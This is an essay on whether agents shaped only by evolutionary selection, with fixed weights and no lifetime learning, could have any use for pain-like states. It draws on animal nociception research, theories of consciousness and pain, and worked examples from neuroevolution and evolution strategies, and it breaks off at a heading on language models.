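# Whether agents shaped by selection alone have any use for pain-like states

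## Evolved agents, fixed weights and pain-like states

Neuroevolution uses simulated evolution to produce artificial neural networks, usually to control something such as a robot, a video game character or a simulated animal looking for food. A programmer creates a population of controllers, lets each one act in its environment, scores it, copies the best with small random changes and discards the rest. In the simplest version, a controller does not change while it acts. If an agent runs onto something harmful, such as a hot patch of floor in a simulated room, its score drops and it probably leaves no copies. But the agent learns nothing, and it will walk onto the next hot patch just as it walked onto the first. People commonly explain pain in animals as a way to learn what to avoid. What use could pain have for an agent that is shaped only by selection and cannot learn from experience?

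### How selection shapes a network

An artificial neural network is a set of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in the next. In an agent, the first units receive sensor readings, the last ones drive movement, and the weights determine which readings lead to which movements. Two networks with the same layout but different weights can behave very differently, so finding a good agent is largely a matter of finding good weights.

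The textbook *Neuroevolution* by Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025) illustrates the basic method with 100 sets of random weights. The algorithm tests each set on the task and records its score as its fitness. It keeps the best 20 sets, discards the rest, and creates 80 new ones from the survivors by crossover, which mixes the weights of two or more parents, and by mutation, which picks a weight at random and changes it at random. These 100 sets form the next generation, and the cycle repeats until one set can do the task.

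Nolfi and Floreano (1999), in *Learning and Evolution*, describe a simple case in which simulated animals lived on a grid scattered with food tokens. Each animal's network received the angle and distance of the nearest food and the move the animal was about to make, and produced the next move: turn left, turn right, step forward or stay put. Fitness was the number of tokens the animal ate in its life. The best 20 of 100 animals left five copies each, and the program altered five randomly chosen weights in the copies. The animals also learned during their lives, adjusting some of their weights to predict what their sensors would register next. The program discarded those adjustments before copying, so offspring received the weights their parent had started life with.

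### Being scored and being taught

In that experiment, selection changed the population by determining which animals left copies, while learning made changes to individual animals that were lost when they died. Nolfi and Floreano point out that evolution uses a single value for each life, whereas an individual receives feedback through its sensors the whole time it is alive, though most of that feedback is only indirectly related to how well it is doing. Without learning, each animal would be a fixed-weight agent, meaning that its connection weights do not change while it acts.

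*The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a chapter of the Risi textbook, includes a few lines of code that run an agent without ever passing it the reward. At every step the agent receives an observation and returns an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, which the program adds to a running total. When the run ends, the evolutionary algorithm uses the total to pick the next weights. Evolution strategies, a variant that moves one parent set of weights toward its better-scoring mutants, use the same end-of-run total. Reinforcement learning, the main rival method, needs a reward at every step because it uses those rewards to improve the agent.

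Engineers regard the evolutionary approach as wasteful. *Evolutionary Algorithms*, a section of an online AI textbook, gives the example of an agent that goes left when going left is a mistake. Ideally, the agent would learn that left is bad in that situation. An evolutionary algorithm instead evaluates the agent's whole policy, meaning its complete set of dispositions to act, after the agent has finished. Policies that go left in that situation will tend to die out, but only indirectly. The correction therefore happens in the lineage, and no individual undergoes it.

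A low score, then, resembles dying without offspring much more than it resembles getting hurt. The two are easy to confuse because programmers use words like "reward" and "penalty" for both. Harm in the simulated world is separate from the points the programmer deducts for it and from any signal inside the agent that it is happening. A programmer can include the harm and the deduction without the signal. For example, an agent may lose ten points for each step on the hot floor but have no heat sensor. Anything pain-like in an evolved agent has to start from a signal the agent receives, and the fitness score is usually not one.

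### Nociception, pain and pain-like states

Nociception is the detection of actual or threatened damage. In animals, specialised sensory neurons called nociceptors detect it and trigger defensive responses. Very simple creatures can also detect damage and defend themselves. Farnsworth and Elwood (2023), in *Why it hurts*, mention Stentor, a single-celled organism that withdraws and guards itself after a noxious stimulus, but they doubt that it feels anything.

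In 2020, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) adopted its current definition of pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles the experience such damage brings. In its notes, the association adds that pain and nociception are different phenomena, and that nobody can infer pain from activity in sensory neurons alone. According to UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain*, a central change was to drop language that relied on a person's ability to describe the experience, and the association's notes now explicitly allow that an animal unable to communicate may be in pain. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, object that the definition prescribes a link with tissue damage and then permits exceptions to it. Whether or not they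 are right, pain in this sense is an experience, so a creature that feels nothing is not in pain.

This makes the definition hard to apply to a sea slug, let alone a simulated one. Walters (2018), in *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods*, avoids this difficulty in a way that also works for machines. Observers have no access to the feelings of an animal that cannot speak, but they can determine by experiment how its internal states affect its behaviour. When pinched hard, the marine snail *Aplysia* pulls in the affected part, squirts ink toward the attack and crawls away, while other behaviour that would compete with its defence shuts down. A pain-like state, in the sense that matters for evolved agents, is an internal state that is triggered by damage or threat and that directs behaviour against the cause or overrides the agent's other aims, whether or not the agent feels anything.

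Walters adds that the behavioural effects of such states were probably the main thing selection acted on when pain mechanisms evolved. In artificial evolution, selection certainly acts on behaviour, because an agent's score depends on what it does. Two agents that behave identically in every situation get the same score, even if only one of them feels something. Experiments on evolved agents can therefore show whether a state is useful, but not whether the agent feels it. Nobody knows how to remove a feeling and keep its behavioural effects to see what the feeling contributed. Some theorists argue from function to feeling by tying felt pain to a capacity for learning or free choice, but their argument needs a further premise that fitness scores do not supply.

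### What a pain-like state can do for an agent

Jason Schukraft described three functions of pleasure and pain in Rethink Priorities' *Differences in the intensity of valenced experience across species* (2020), a report on whether some species suffer more intensely than others. Valenced experience is experience that feels good or bad. Schukraft was writing about feelings, but each function applies equally well to a state that nobody feels.

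The first is to raise an alarm by representing information that matters for survival. An animal with an injured leg feels a stab of pain when it moves the leg a certain way. The pain indicates where the damage is and roughly how bad it is, and the animal rests the leg. Schukraft points to people with congenital analgesia, who cannot feel pain and almost always die young. This is strong evidence that the pain system as a whole helps humans survive, but it does not isolate the effect of the alarm, because these people also cannot learn from pain.

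An animal with several needs at once requires more than an alarm. A hungry animal that senses a predator has to give up either a meal or some of its safety, and a shared scale of good and bad lets it weigh the two. This is the prioritising role, and neuroscientists have found some of the neural circuitry for it. Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, identified neurons in the mouse brainstem that respond to noxious stimuli and project to the hypothalamus, a centre for the control of feeding. Activating them made mice eat much less often and work less hard for food. Hunger can also suppress pain. The paper *Sex differences in the role of parabrachial in nociception and pain* cites evidence that hunger dampens the pain of inflammation, as one would expect of a system that ranks needs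 instead of always putting the latest injury first.

Prioritising one harm can leave an animal exposed to others. Trout normally avoid unfamiliar objects. Elwood's *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* describes an experiment in which trout with acid injected into their lips stopped avoiding such objects, while trout given both acid and morphine still avoided them. The usual interpretation is that pain had taken over the fish's attention.

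The remaining function of pain-like states is teaching. An animal that feels ill after eating spoiled meat enough times learns to avoid it. Schukraft calls learning one of the most important functions of valenced experience and quotes researchers who consider it the key function of pain. He also reports a speculation based on this view, that short-lived animals may be less sensitive to pain because they have little time to benefit from what they learn. Such animals would still benefit from a warning of imminent death, but they could do without the mild unpleasantness that steers a longer-lived animal away from food that is slightly bad for it. The speculation may be wrong about real animals, but it implies that pain can be useful as an alarm even when it isn't useful for learning.

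A very small agent makes the separation exact. Give it two inputs, hunger and damage, and two drives:

- drive to feed = 1 × hunger
- drive to retreat = 2 × damage

The agent follows whichever drive is larger. With hunger at 1 and damage at 0, it eats. If damage rises to 1, the drive to retreat is 2 and the agent leaves. If hunger is 3 when damage is 1, it keeps eating. The damage signal acts as an alarm, and comparing the drives sets a priority, but the weights stay at 1 for hunger and 2 for damage. Once the damage stops and hunger is 1, the agent goes back to eating in the place where it was damaged, because the same inputs always produce the same action. An agent that had learned from the damage would stay away even when nothing was hurting it.

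Lifetime learning means a lasting change in behaviour caused by the agent's own experience. Staying away would be such a change, so the teaching role requires lifetime learning by definition. The other two roles do not, even if learning often improves them in practice. Fixed weights alone do not rule out teaching. Nolfi and Floreano cite networks from 1995 whose weights never changed but which appeared from the outside to learn from reward, because their ongoing activity held the memory. The small agent above has no such memory.

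### The removal test

To call a state useful is to make a claim about what would happen without it. A state is of use to an agent if removing it would lower the agent's expected fitness:

use = (expected fitness with the state) − (expected fitness without it)

A positive result means that the state is useful. The result is an expected value because a state can badly harm an agent on one occasion and still benefit it on average over many lives. It also depends on the environment, since a heat alarm is useless in a world without heat. Researchers can easily run the test in a simulation by holding one internal signal at zero and running the agent again with everything else unchanged. This compares the agent with the same agent missing one part. A population that evolved without that part for many more generations might compensate in some other way, so a state can pass the test without being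 indispensable.

Experimenters have come close to running the test on a live animal. After an injury, many animals become more responsive to later threats, a change known as nociceptive sensitisation. For *Nociceptive Sensitization Reduces Predation Risk* (2014), Crook, Dickson and colleagues injured squid on one arm, gave some of them a brief anaesthetic that stopped sensitisation from developing, and later put them in with black sea bass. Six hours after the injury, the squid showed no measurable change in swimming, but the fish still went after them from further away than they did uninjured squid, with or without the anaesthetic. Injured squid that had become sensitised began their defences earlier and survived more often than those that had received the anaesthetic.

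In *Squid nociception helps them beat their predators* (2014), the biologist Zen Faulkes estimated from the published figure that about 75% of uninjured squid escaped, compared with about 50% of injured squid and about 25% of injured squid given the anaesthetic. The sensitised state thus raised an injured squid's chance of survival by about 25 percentage points. The anaesthetic made no such difference to uninjured squid, which is evidence that the drug itself did not make the animals easy prey. *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens*, a review, reports similar heightened vigilance after injury in caterpillars, fruit flies and mice. The squid experiment is stronger because it measured survival, whereas the findings the review lists for those other animals concern how readily they respond.

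Even so, the squid evidence does not answer the question about agents that cannot learn. Sensitisation is a lasting change caused by an animal's own experience, so it counts as lifetime learning, although it makes the squid jumpier in general and the squid learns nothing from it about what caused the wound.

A withdrawal reflex avoids that complication. Suppose an agent in the room with hot patches walks onto four of them in an average life and loses one point for every step it spends there. An inherited connection from its heat sensor to its motors makes it back off after a single step, so it loses four points. Without the connection, the agent would stay for five steps on each patch and lose twenty. If nothing else about its life changes, the reflex is worth sixteen points. In a room with no hot patches it would be worth nothing, and if the sensor misfired near food it could do net harm.

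At some point a mutation happened to strengthen the connection, and the agents that carried it lost fewer points and left more copies. No agent in that lineage ever learned that heat is bad. The signal in the connection barely qualifies as a pain-like state, because it is internal, heat triggers it, and it turns the agent away from the heat. So a fixed-weight agent can have a use for something pain-like, at least in this minimal form. Whether it could have a use for anything richer is much less clear. Farnsworth and Elwood also observe that automatic withdrawal is often enough to protect the body, and they conclude that protection from acute injury cannot be the whole explanation of why pain hurts.

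## The argument that pain is useful only to creatures that learn or choose

If inherited reflexes take care of withdrawal, pain needs some other job, and several theorists have concluded that the job is to guide learning or choice. Creatures that can do neither would have no use for it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Pain is costly.
2. Selection removes costly traits that have no use.
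3. Inherited responses can do everything that pain does, except guide learning or choice.
4. Therefore, creatures whose behaviour is wholly pre-programmed should not have pain.

An agent with fixed weights and no memory seems to be the clearest example of a creature that, according to this argument, has no use for pain. But the argument differs considerably depending on whether "pain" means an experience or a pain-like state that may be unfelt.

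### Ng's axioms

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), turned the argument into a small deductive system. Ng wanted to know which species can enjoy life or suffer, and started from four axioms:

1. In the long run, evolution eliminates any major mechanism that does not contribute to fitness.
2. Consciousness contributes to fitness only by affecting what the individual does.
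3. It affects what the individual does by influencing choices, through a system of reward and punishment.
4. Consciousness is a major evolved function of the nervous system.

Ng argues that consciousness must contribute to fitness, because it is a major evolved mechanism (axiom 4) and would otherwise have disappeared (axiom 1). It can contribute only through behaviour (axiom 2), which it affects through choice (axiom 3). A species that makes choices is "plastic" in Ng's sense, meaning that an individual can respond to the same situation in different ways instead of having one response fixed by its genes. So all conscious species are plastic, apart from short-lived mutants, and a species without plastic behaviour is not conscious and therefore cannot feel pain. Ng uses "plastic" to describe behaviour, while neural network researchers use "plasticity" for changes in connection weights, and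 the two need not occur together.

Ng also considers a stronger version of axiom 3, in which consciousness influences choice only through reward and punishment. This would mean that every conscious species can feel good or bad. Ng admits that this version is more debatable, since people seem to do some things consciously without seeking pleasure or avoiding pain, such as moving their heads out of the way of a falling log.

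Ng explicitly denies that learning proves consciousness. A chess program can learn from its games, and a frog's spinal cord can still learn a little after experimenters disconnect it from the brain. Ng derives the claim that consciousness requires plasticity, but assumes the converse, that all plastic species are conscious, as a fifth axiom. Ng supports this axiom by arguing that it is hard to imagine an unconscious organism making flexible choices that its genes have not fixed.

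Under Ng's classification of learning, the chess program and the spinal cord are not counterexamples. Ng does not count habituation, in which a response to a repeated stimulus fades, or imprinting as plastic, because the genes fix how the learning goes. In a note, Ng puts pre-programmed conditioning in the same class, arguing that it involves no real choice. Macaques that wash potatoes and sheepdogs that herd do count as plastic. On this classification, even an evolved agent that adjusts its own weights by an inherited rule could be non-plastic. Ng draws the line at real choice, but explains how to recognise it only by contrasting it with automatic responses and giving a handful of examples.

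That makes axiom 3 the weak point. It excludes the possibility that consciousness improves an automatic response, for instance by making one need override another. Ng's main example of an automatic response is the withdrawal reflex, in which pain comes too late to help the movement, although it may motivate the animal to avoid burning itself again. But a conflict between hunger and injury can last for hours, and axiom 3 gives no reason why a state that settles such a conflict automatically could not be conscious. Ng also concedes that the axiom is probably false if consciousness always comes after the brain has made its decisions. Ng (2016) later added, in *Consciousness and evolutionary biology*, that movement towards light can be completely hard-wired, with no feeling involved. This is true, but such movement, like the withdrawal reflex, involves no conflict between needs.

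### What pain costs and what selection removes

The first premise is easier to support for brains than for pain. Ng points out that the human brain makes up 2–3% of body weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy, and infers that the functions behind consciousness must use some of it. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much energy pain adds in an animal that already has damage detectors and a brain to control its movements. Pain can also change behaviour in ways that put an animal at risk. The trout that stopped avoiding unfamiliar objects after an injection of acid would have been easier prey in a river.

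In a simulation, the programmer decides what lowers fitness. Suppose every network has the same number of units and fitness depends only on food and damage. Selection then does not act against a damage signal that passes through one unit and has no effect. Mutations may eventually scramble the signal, but they may also leave it in place for the whole run. The first premise holds for such agents only if the programmer lowers their fitness for using units or connections, or if the signal interferes with something else.

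Ng restricts the second premise too. Evolution builds on whatever is already there, so some minor remnants persist for long periods, and some traits arise as by-products. Ng's first axiom therefore covers only major mechanisms in evolutionary equilibrium, and Ng argues that consciousness was far too large a step in the history of life to be a minor remnant. For artificial evolution, the equilibrium condition matters more. A run of a few hundred generations may end long before selection has removed everything useless. A damage signal in an evolved agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent has a use for it, and the removal test provides much better evidence.

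### Rules and forecasts

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which Farnsworth and Elwood defend in detail. They argue that an organism following a rule of the form "if in state S do X", however complicated, gains nothing from the motivation that pain could provide, because the rule already determines whether it protects an injury or keeps fighting. The organism could inherit the whole rule, including shifts in sensitivity after repeated stimulation. On their account, pain becomes useful when an organism predicts the results of several possible actions, compares them and is free to choose.

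They describe four reactive designs, which respond only to what the sensors report:

- Each sensor controls its own action. As in a thermostat, the action starts when the reading departs far enough from a set point.
- The channels also affect each other, so that a large error in one makes the action belonging to the other less likely.
- Errors from several sensors add up to trigger a single action, such as escape.
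- The errors add up to a general arousal signal, which shifts the thresholds for several different actions.

If injury drives the arousal signal in the last design, that signal is already a pain-like state that can suppress feeding in favour of escape. The signal would pass the removal test if cutting it made the organism keep feeding while something ate it. So even an organism that Farnsworth and Elwood classify as an automaton can have a use for a pain-like state, although they would deny that it has a use for pain.

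Farnsworth and Elwood's anticipatory designs add forward models, which predict the sensory result of an action before the body carries it out. Engineers already use forward models to refine movements. In Farnsworth and Elwood's version, each available action has its own forward model, which forecasts how good or bad the result will be. A hormone might carry this forecast, raising or lowering the threshold for the action. The two actions in their diagram also inhibit each other, which prevents dithering. Reinforcement learning trains the forecasts, but the routines that carry out the actions are pre-programmed.

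The complete design includes a model of the organism itself. When damage signals indicate that the organism is far from its goals, this self-model enters a particular state and releases hormones. The hormones make escape and guarding much easier to trigger, and almost all other behavior harder. Farnsworth and Elwood identify the feeling of pain with being in that state.

An obvious objection is that predicting and comparing is itself an algorithm, which selection could build into fixed weights. Imagine an agent that sees food on the far side of a hot strip of floor. It inherits connections that predict the food, damage and effort that each move will bring, and it scores each move:

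value = predicted food − 2 × predicted damage − predicted effort

| Move | Food | Damage | Effort | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the strip | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go around it | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent goes around the hot strip, because going around is worth 2 and crossing is worth 1. If a wall blocks the way around, it crosses, because 1 is more than 0. If the strip is also twice as hot, crossing is worth −1 and the agent stays where it is. It predicts outcomes, compares them on a single scale and acts differently as circumstances change, yet selection set every number in it, and its behaviour could be rewritten as a long list of "if in state S do X" rules. The predicted damage is a pain-like state, and it is useful because without it crossing would appear to be worth 3, and the agent would burn itself for a real gain of 1 when it could have had 2.

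Farnsworth and Elwood partly accept this. They write that "Anticipation, alone, does not require pain", and agree that a finite state automaton, a machine with a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them, could anticipate in a simple way. But they deny that such a machine could replace genuine evaluation. They argue that evaluation involves an indeterminate number of states and belongs to the whole organism, whose goals determine the choice. To show how many states a modest system can have, they cite an artificial network of 70 nodes that learned to solve a maze and had more than 10²¹ possible states. They estimate that 1% of a fruit fly's neurons could provide 10³⁰⁰ states.

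Those numbers rule out a written list of rules but not an algorithm, because a short formula can cover more situations than anyone could list. The 70-node network was itself an artificial computing system. The appeal to the whole organism does not help much either, because the choice in the table also depends on all of the agent's parts working together.

A better defence would be that an animal's forecasts come from its own experience, so its genes have not fixed its choices. But then the argument depends on learning, and choice adds nothing to it. If experience is not essential, selection could have supplied the forecasts. Farnsworth and Elwood allow for this, since the memories in their complete design can be "either experienced or pre-programmed".

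Farnsworth and Elwood regard trade-offs as probably the best evidence for free choice in response to harm. In one experiment, goldfish were trained to feed in one part of a tank and then given electric shocks there. Hungrier fish spent more time in the shock zone, and stronger shocks made the fish more likely to escape. Hermit crabs shocked inside their shells are less likely to leave if the shell is a good one, and the smell of a predator also affects whether they leave. Farnsworth and Elwood doubt that an inbuilt algorithm could produce such behaviour, because it would have to be complex and the situations seem new to the animals.

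But the small agent with fixed drives to feed and to retreat makes the same kind of trade-off using two numbers. The goldfish may well be doing something richer, but the trade-off alone doesn't show that. A study of hermit crabs gives better evidence of prediction, though nothing in it hurt the crabs. Experimenters lengthened the crabs' shells with plastic plates. On their first attempt to pass an obstacle, before they had collided with anything, the crabs turned their shells further than usual.

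### Goals instead of responses

Ng argues that evolution does not rely on inherited rules alone, though they can do a lot, because programming the best response to every combination of circumstances would take too many resources. The European oystercatcher, a bird that feeds mainly on mussels, has to learn how to open them, and slow learners often die. An inborn technique would save the slow learners, but oystercatchers probably could not adapt it to other shellfish, as they do with the learned one.

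Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, similarly argues that it is far more efficient for genes to specify rewards and punishers, and let the animal find actions that obtain or avoid them, than to specify the responses themselves. A punisher is anything an animal will work to escape or avoid. Genes can specify responses to a few stimuli, as when a chicken pecks at anything that looks like grain, but doing so for many stimuli would take a great deal of genetic information and leave the animal inflexible. Rolls estimates that there are about 100 inborn rewards and punishers, including pain.

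Rolls distinguishes goal-directed action from two simpler arrangements, taxes and habits. A taxis is a fixed movement towards or away from something, such as a single-celled *Euglena* swimming towards light. In a habit, a stimulus triggers a response that past rewards have strengthened, and the response continues for a while even after the reward has lost its value. A goal-directed animal stops as soon as it no longer wants the goal. It can also learn arbitrary actions to reach the goal. For example, a rat can learn either to raise or to lower its tail for the same food. Rolls holds that only goal-directed action needs an emotional state between the stimulus and the action. Animals show very little sign of emotion once avoiding something harmful has become a habit.

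An inherited value for damage helps an evolved agent only if the agent can turn that value into different actions. It could do so by learning, or by forecasting as in the example of the hot strip. In a simple world, a direct connection from the heat sensor to the motors requires just as little machinery. The economy argument is also weaker for neural networks than for lists of responses, because a network does not store each response separately. Two weights can handle every combination of hunger and damage. Rolls's argument is strongest where no simple formula covers the situations an agent will meet, as is roughly the case for the oystercatcher.

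The most serious objection to using Rolls's theory as an account of felt pain comes from Rolls's own text. Rolls notes that in habit learning a punisher need not feel like anything, and only has to make the response before it less likely. Even the emotional states that guide goal-directed action may not be conscious. Rolls links conscious feeling to a further system that reasons in several steps and corrects its own reasoning, but calls this only a plausibility argument. *Animal emotion*, a review of how researchers define emotion, describes Rolls's definition as close to an operational one, because experimenters apply it by measuring what an animal will work for. This makes the definition easy to apply to a simulated agent, but an agent that meets it need not be in pain.

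### Felt pain as a price

In *A possible evolutionary function of phenomenal conscious experience of pain* (2021), Kolodny, Moyal and Edelman start from this gap between information and feeling. They review the functions usually attributed to pain. A reflex can pull the body away from harm. To avoid the harm later, the animal must store the information that something is harmful. Learning from a bad outcome requires credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions were responsible. Engineers already build systems that do all this with numbers, and Kolodny and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose reward function favors avoiding danger. They conclude that if felt pain has a function of its own, it must be something other than motivation, avoidance or credit assignment.

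This conclusion weakens the third premise because it makes an exception for learning. If a system can learn from harm without feeling anything, learning does not explain felt pain any better than withdrawal does.

Kolodny and colleagues base their own proposal on the biology of signals. A peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because a weak bird could not grow and carry one. They suggest that something similar happens inside a brain, where many competing processes, which they call actors, each promote a plan of action. When somebody reaches into a bramble thicket for blackberries, one actor promotes pushing on through the thorns and another promotes pulling back. The brain needs a measure of how reliable each actor's confidence is. On their account, it therefore imposes an equal burden on every actor that competes for control, and felt pain consists in bearing that burden.

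Each actor has a balance, which stands for its reserves of confidence. Taking part uses up some of the balance, and the outcome then adds to it or reduces it further. Suppose two actors start with 9 and each attempt takes 3. One has a plan that works and gets back 4 each time, so its balance grows by 1. The other is overconfident and gets back only 1, so it loses 2 each time. After four attempts it has 1 left, which is too little to try again. The balance is separate from the reward because it also reflects what it took to get the reward. If the blackberries were sweet but the scratches were terrible, the actor that pushed on may have less confidence next time.

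The architecture is a version of the actor-critic method in reinforcement learning, in which a critic evaluates outcomes and adjusts the actors. Kolodny and colleagues suggest that loops connecting the cortex with the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, could implement it. They predict that these loops carry a record of confidence, which pain reduces and good outcomes restore. They also predict that adding pain-like costs to an artificial actor-critic system should improve its performance, but they leave that experiment to future work.

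The mechanism does almost nothing in an agent that doesn't learn. If the balances never change, an actor that starts with 9 always has a large enough balance, however badly its plans turn out, and an actor that starts with 2 never does. Selection would have to set the balances, and it could just as easily set the weights that decide which plan wins. All the parts of an evolved agent also share one score, so selection already works against a drive that takes control too often. The proposal therefore gives felt pain no clear use in an agent without lifetime learning. The mechanism doesn't strictly require changing weights, though, because a network could in principle hold the balances in its ongoing activity.

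The proposal also faces a question that Kolodny and colleagues raise about other accounts, which is why a numerical penalty should hurt. They answer that feeling may be inseparable from the right kind of computation, as several theories of consciousness hold, including their own. They also ask why pain should work better than wiring the critic directly to suppress the actor at fault, and they reply, "It isn't necessarily." Evolution may have arrived at a painful system by chance and then been stuck with it, much as a brood of chicks can get stuck competing through begging that uses a lot of energy.

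### The use of a state and the use of feeling it

The removal test measures the use of a state. A second comparison would be needed for the use of feeling it:

use of feeling = (expected fitness with the felt state) − (expected fitness with an unfelt state that works in the same way)

If an unfelt state works in the same way as a felt one, behaviour and fitness stay the same, so the difference in fitness is zero. If the feeling does change behaviour, no unfelt state works in quite the same way, so there is no equivalent unfelt state to compare it with. This is equally true of reflexes, choices and learning.

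The third premise therefore fails if "pain" means a pain-like state, because such a state can be part of how inherited responses work. The arousal signal and the predicted damage are both examples. If "pain" means an experience, the premise is plausible, but its exception for learning and choice needs a defence, since those can apparently run without experience too. *Phenomenal consciousness* quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's more general point that, as far as anybody knows, our minds could do everything they do just as well without being conscious.

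Real cases do not separate the two kinds of use cleanly. Kolodny and colleagues discuss patients who had part of the cingulate cortex removed to relieve severe chronic pain. Afterwards the patients said they could still feel the pain but did not mind it. This is about as close as anyone has come to removing the hurt while keeping the information. But the removed tissue also influences behaviour in other ways, so any harm that follows could come from losing those effects rather than from losing the hurt.

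*The social origins of consciousness* recounts William James's argument against the view that feelings have no effects. James pointed out that harmful things mostly hurt and beneficial things mostly feel good. If feelings did nothing, selection could not have produced this match, and burning might just as well feel pleasant. *The value of consciousness* builds on the same match. It argues that experience probably evolved to signal to an animal roughly how good or bad something is for it, so that the animal can respond well without understanding survival or reproduction.

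James's argument works well against the view that feelings are separate from everything the brain does. It is weaker if the feeling and the useful state are inseparable. According to *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, consciousness may be an adaptation, an inseparable part of something else that is an adaptation, or a useless by-product. On the second option, pain corresponds to harm because selection shaped a state that corresponds to harm, and the feeling comes with that state. A fixed-weight agent with the right kind of state would then feel pain even if the feeling contributed nothing extra. We cannot tell from evolutionary reasoning alone which kind of state that is. *How to Live in the Moment* similarly criticizes research that starts from evolution, arguing that theories about the function of consciousness need to be tested on humans and other animals.

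Lacalli (2024), in *The function(s) of consciousness*, argues that consciousness lets an animal change pre-programmed behaviour in real time instead of over generations. A fixed-weight agent that cannot change in its lifetime would not get this benefit. But a learning rule can also change behaviour quickly, and Lacalli accepts that this general benefit does not explain why consciousness first evolved.

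### Open-ended learning as a marker

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka look for a kind of learning so demanding that any animal capable of it must also be conscious, rather than asking what feeling adds to learning. They call this kind unlimited associative learning. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) presents it as a marker of the evolutionary transition from non-conscious to conscious life.

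The method comes from the chemist Tibor Gánti's work on the origin of life. Gánti listed features that most scientists attribute to living things, then looked for one capacity that would require all of them. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, list features that most researchers attribute to minimal consciousness, such as perceiving an object as a unified whole, distinguishing oneself from the world and giving the same thing different values in different conditions. An animal with unlimited associative learning, they argue, must have the whole set. It can do the following:

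- learn about new combinations of features, such as a particular colour, shape and smell together;
- learn that the same thing is good in one setting and bad in another;
- connect a signal with an outcome that comes after a delay;
- use what it has already learned as the basis for learning something else.

Jablonka and Ginsburg report that researchers have found this ability in all the vertebrates they have tested, in some arthropods, and in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. They infer from fossil brains that it first appeared in vertebrates and arthropods during the Cambrian, roughly 540 to 485 million years ago. Because they exclude simpler associative learning, their claim is much narrower than the claim that pain exists wherever animals learn from harm.

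An animal can still feel something before it has learned anything. Jablonka and Ginsburg hold that human babies are conscious because they are born with the kind of brain that evolved for open-ended learning, even though they do that learning later. A knee-jerk reflex needs no consciousness, but a person feels it when the signal reaches such a brain. So on their theory, an animal can feel pain because its species evolved to learn, even if a particular episode of pain teaches it nothing.

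Jablonka and Ginsburg describe pain as information that the body is far from its normal state, and they think that open-ended learners suffer more than is useful. An animal that has learned to react to partial signs of danger will often react when there is no danger. Nesse's "smoke detector principle" explains why these false alarms persist under selection, since they usually do less harm than missing a real danger. Jablonka and Ginsburg suggest that the first conscious animals suffered the most, until active forgetting evolved and gave partial relief.

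Walter Veit and Louis Irwin regard the marker as too demanding, because an animal with a simple sense of self might evaluate things through feelings without being able to learn so flexibly. If they are right, failing the test is little evidence that an animal feels no pain. Nicholas Humphrey raises a more serious objection. He accepts that open-ended learning may indicate "cognitive consciousness", in which information becomes available throughout the brain, but denies that this involves any feeling. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that open-ended learning requires a sense of self along with everything else on their list. But the items on that list are things a mind can do, and Humphrey can accept that an animal has all of them without accepting that it feels anything. Jablonka and Ginsburg themselves acknowledge some gap between experience and descriptions of behaviour and brain activity.

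*In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's 2019 book, cites experiments in which people acquired fear responses to stimuli they did not consciously perceive. Ginsburg and Jablonka can classify this as limited learning, so it does not refute their view, but they still need evidence that open-ended learning is different.

Jablonka and Ginsburg have proposed two tests. The first uses backward masking, in which an experimenter shows an image and follows it so quickly with another that people do not consciously see the first. Jablonka and Ginsburg predict that masking will stop people from learning about the hidden image in the open-ended way, but not in simpler ways. They make a similar prediction for people with blindsight, who can respond to objects in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. Both tests depend on people's reports of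 what they did and did not see. No one would have reason to trust such a report from a simulated agent, and Jablonka and Ginsburg propose their marker only for living organisms.

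## Controllers with no memory, and trained networks whose weights are frozen

A memoryless controller, the simplest kind of evolved controller, is about as far from an open-ended learner as an agent can get. It turns its current input directly into an action and carries nothing over to the next step. Engineers have produced such controllers on a large scale with evolution strategies, and the arithmetic of that method makes it easy to see where the score is used.

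### How an evolution strategy uses a score

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a version that keeps one shared set of weights and repeats four steps:

1. Make n copies of the shared weights and add random noise to each. The noise is a perturbation, written ε, multiplied by a small number σ (sigma) that sets its size.
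2. Run each copy in its environment for a whole episode, such as one game.
3. Record each copy's total score, F.
4. Move the shared weights towards the perturbations that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

The last step uses this formula, in which α is the step size:

change in shared weights = (α / (n × σ)) × sum of (F × ε)

Take a network with a single weight of 0.5. Let σ be 0.1 and let the two perturbations be +1 and −1, so that the copies have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The first copy scores 3 and the second scores −5. With a step size of 0.001:

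change = 0.001 / (2 × 0.1) × (3 × 1 + (−5) × (−1)) = 0.005 × 8 = 0.04

The shared weight rises to 0.54. The copy that scored −5 influenced the result more than the copy that scored 3, but it never received the −5, because its episode ended before the program calculated the sum.

The weight change depends on the difference between the two scores, so the −5 is not a punishment merely because it is negative. If the programmer had added 100 to every score, the copies would have scored 103 and 95, the difference would still have been 8, and the weight would have risen by the same 0.04. The added 100s cancel because the two perturbations are mirror images, and Salimans and colleagues always ran their perturbations in such pairs. They also replaced the scores with ranks before each update, so the −5 would count only as second place out of two.

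### From Atari games to language models

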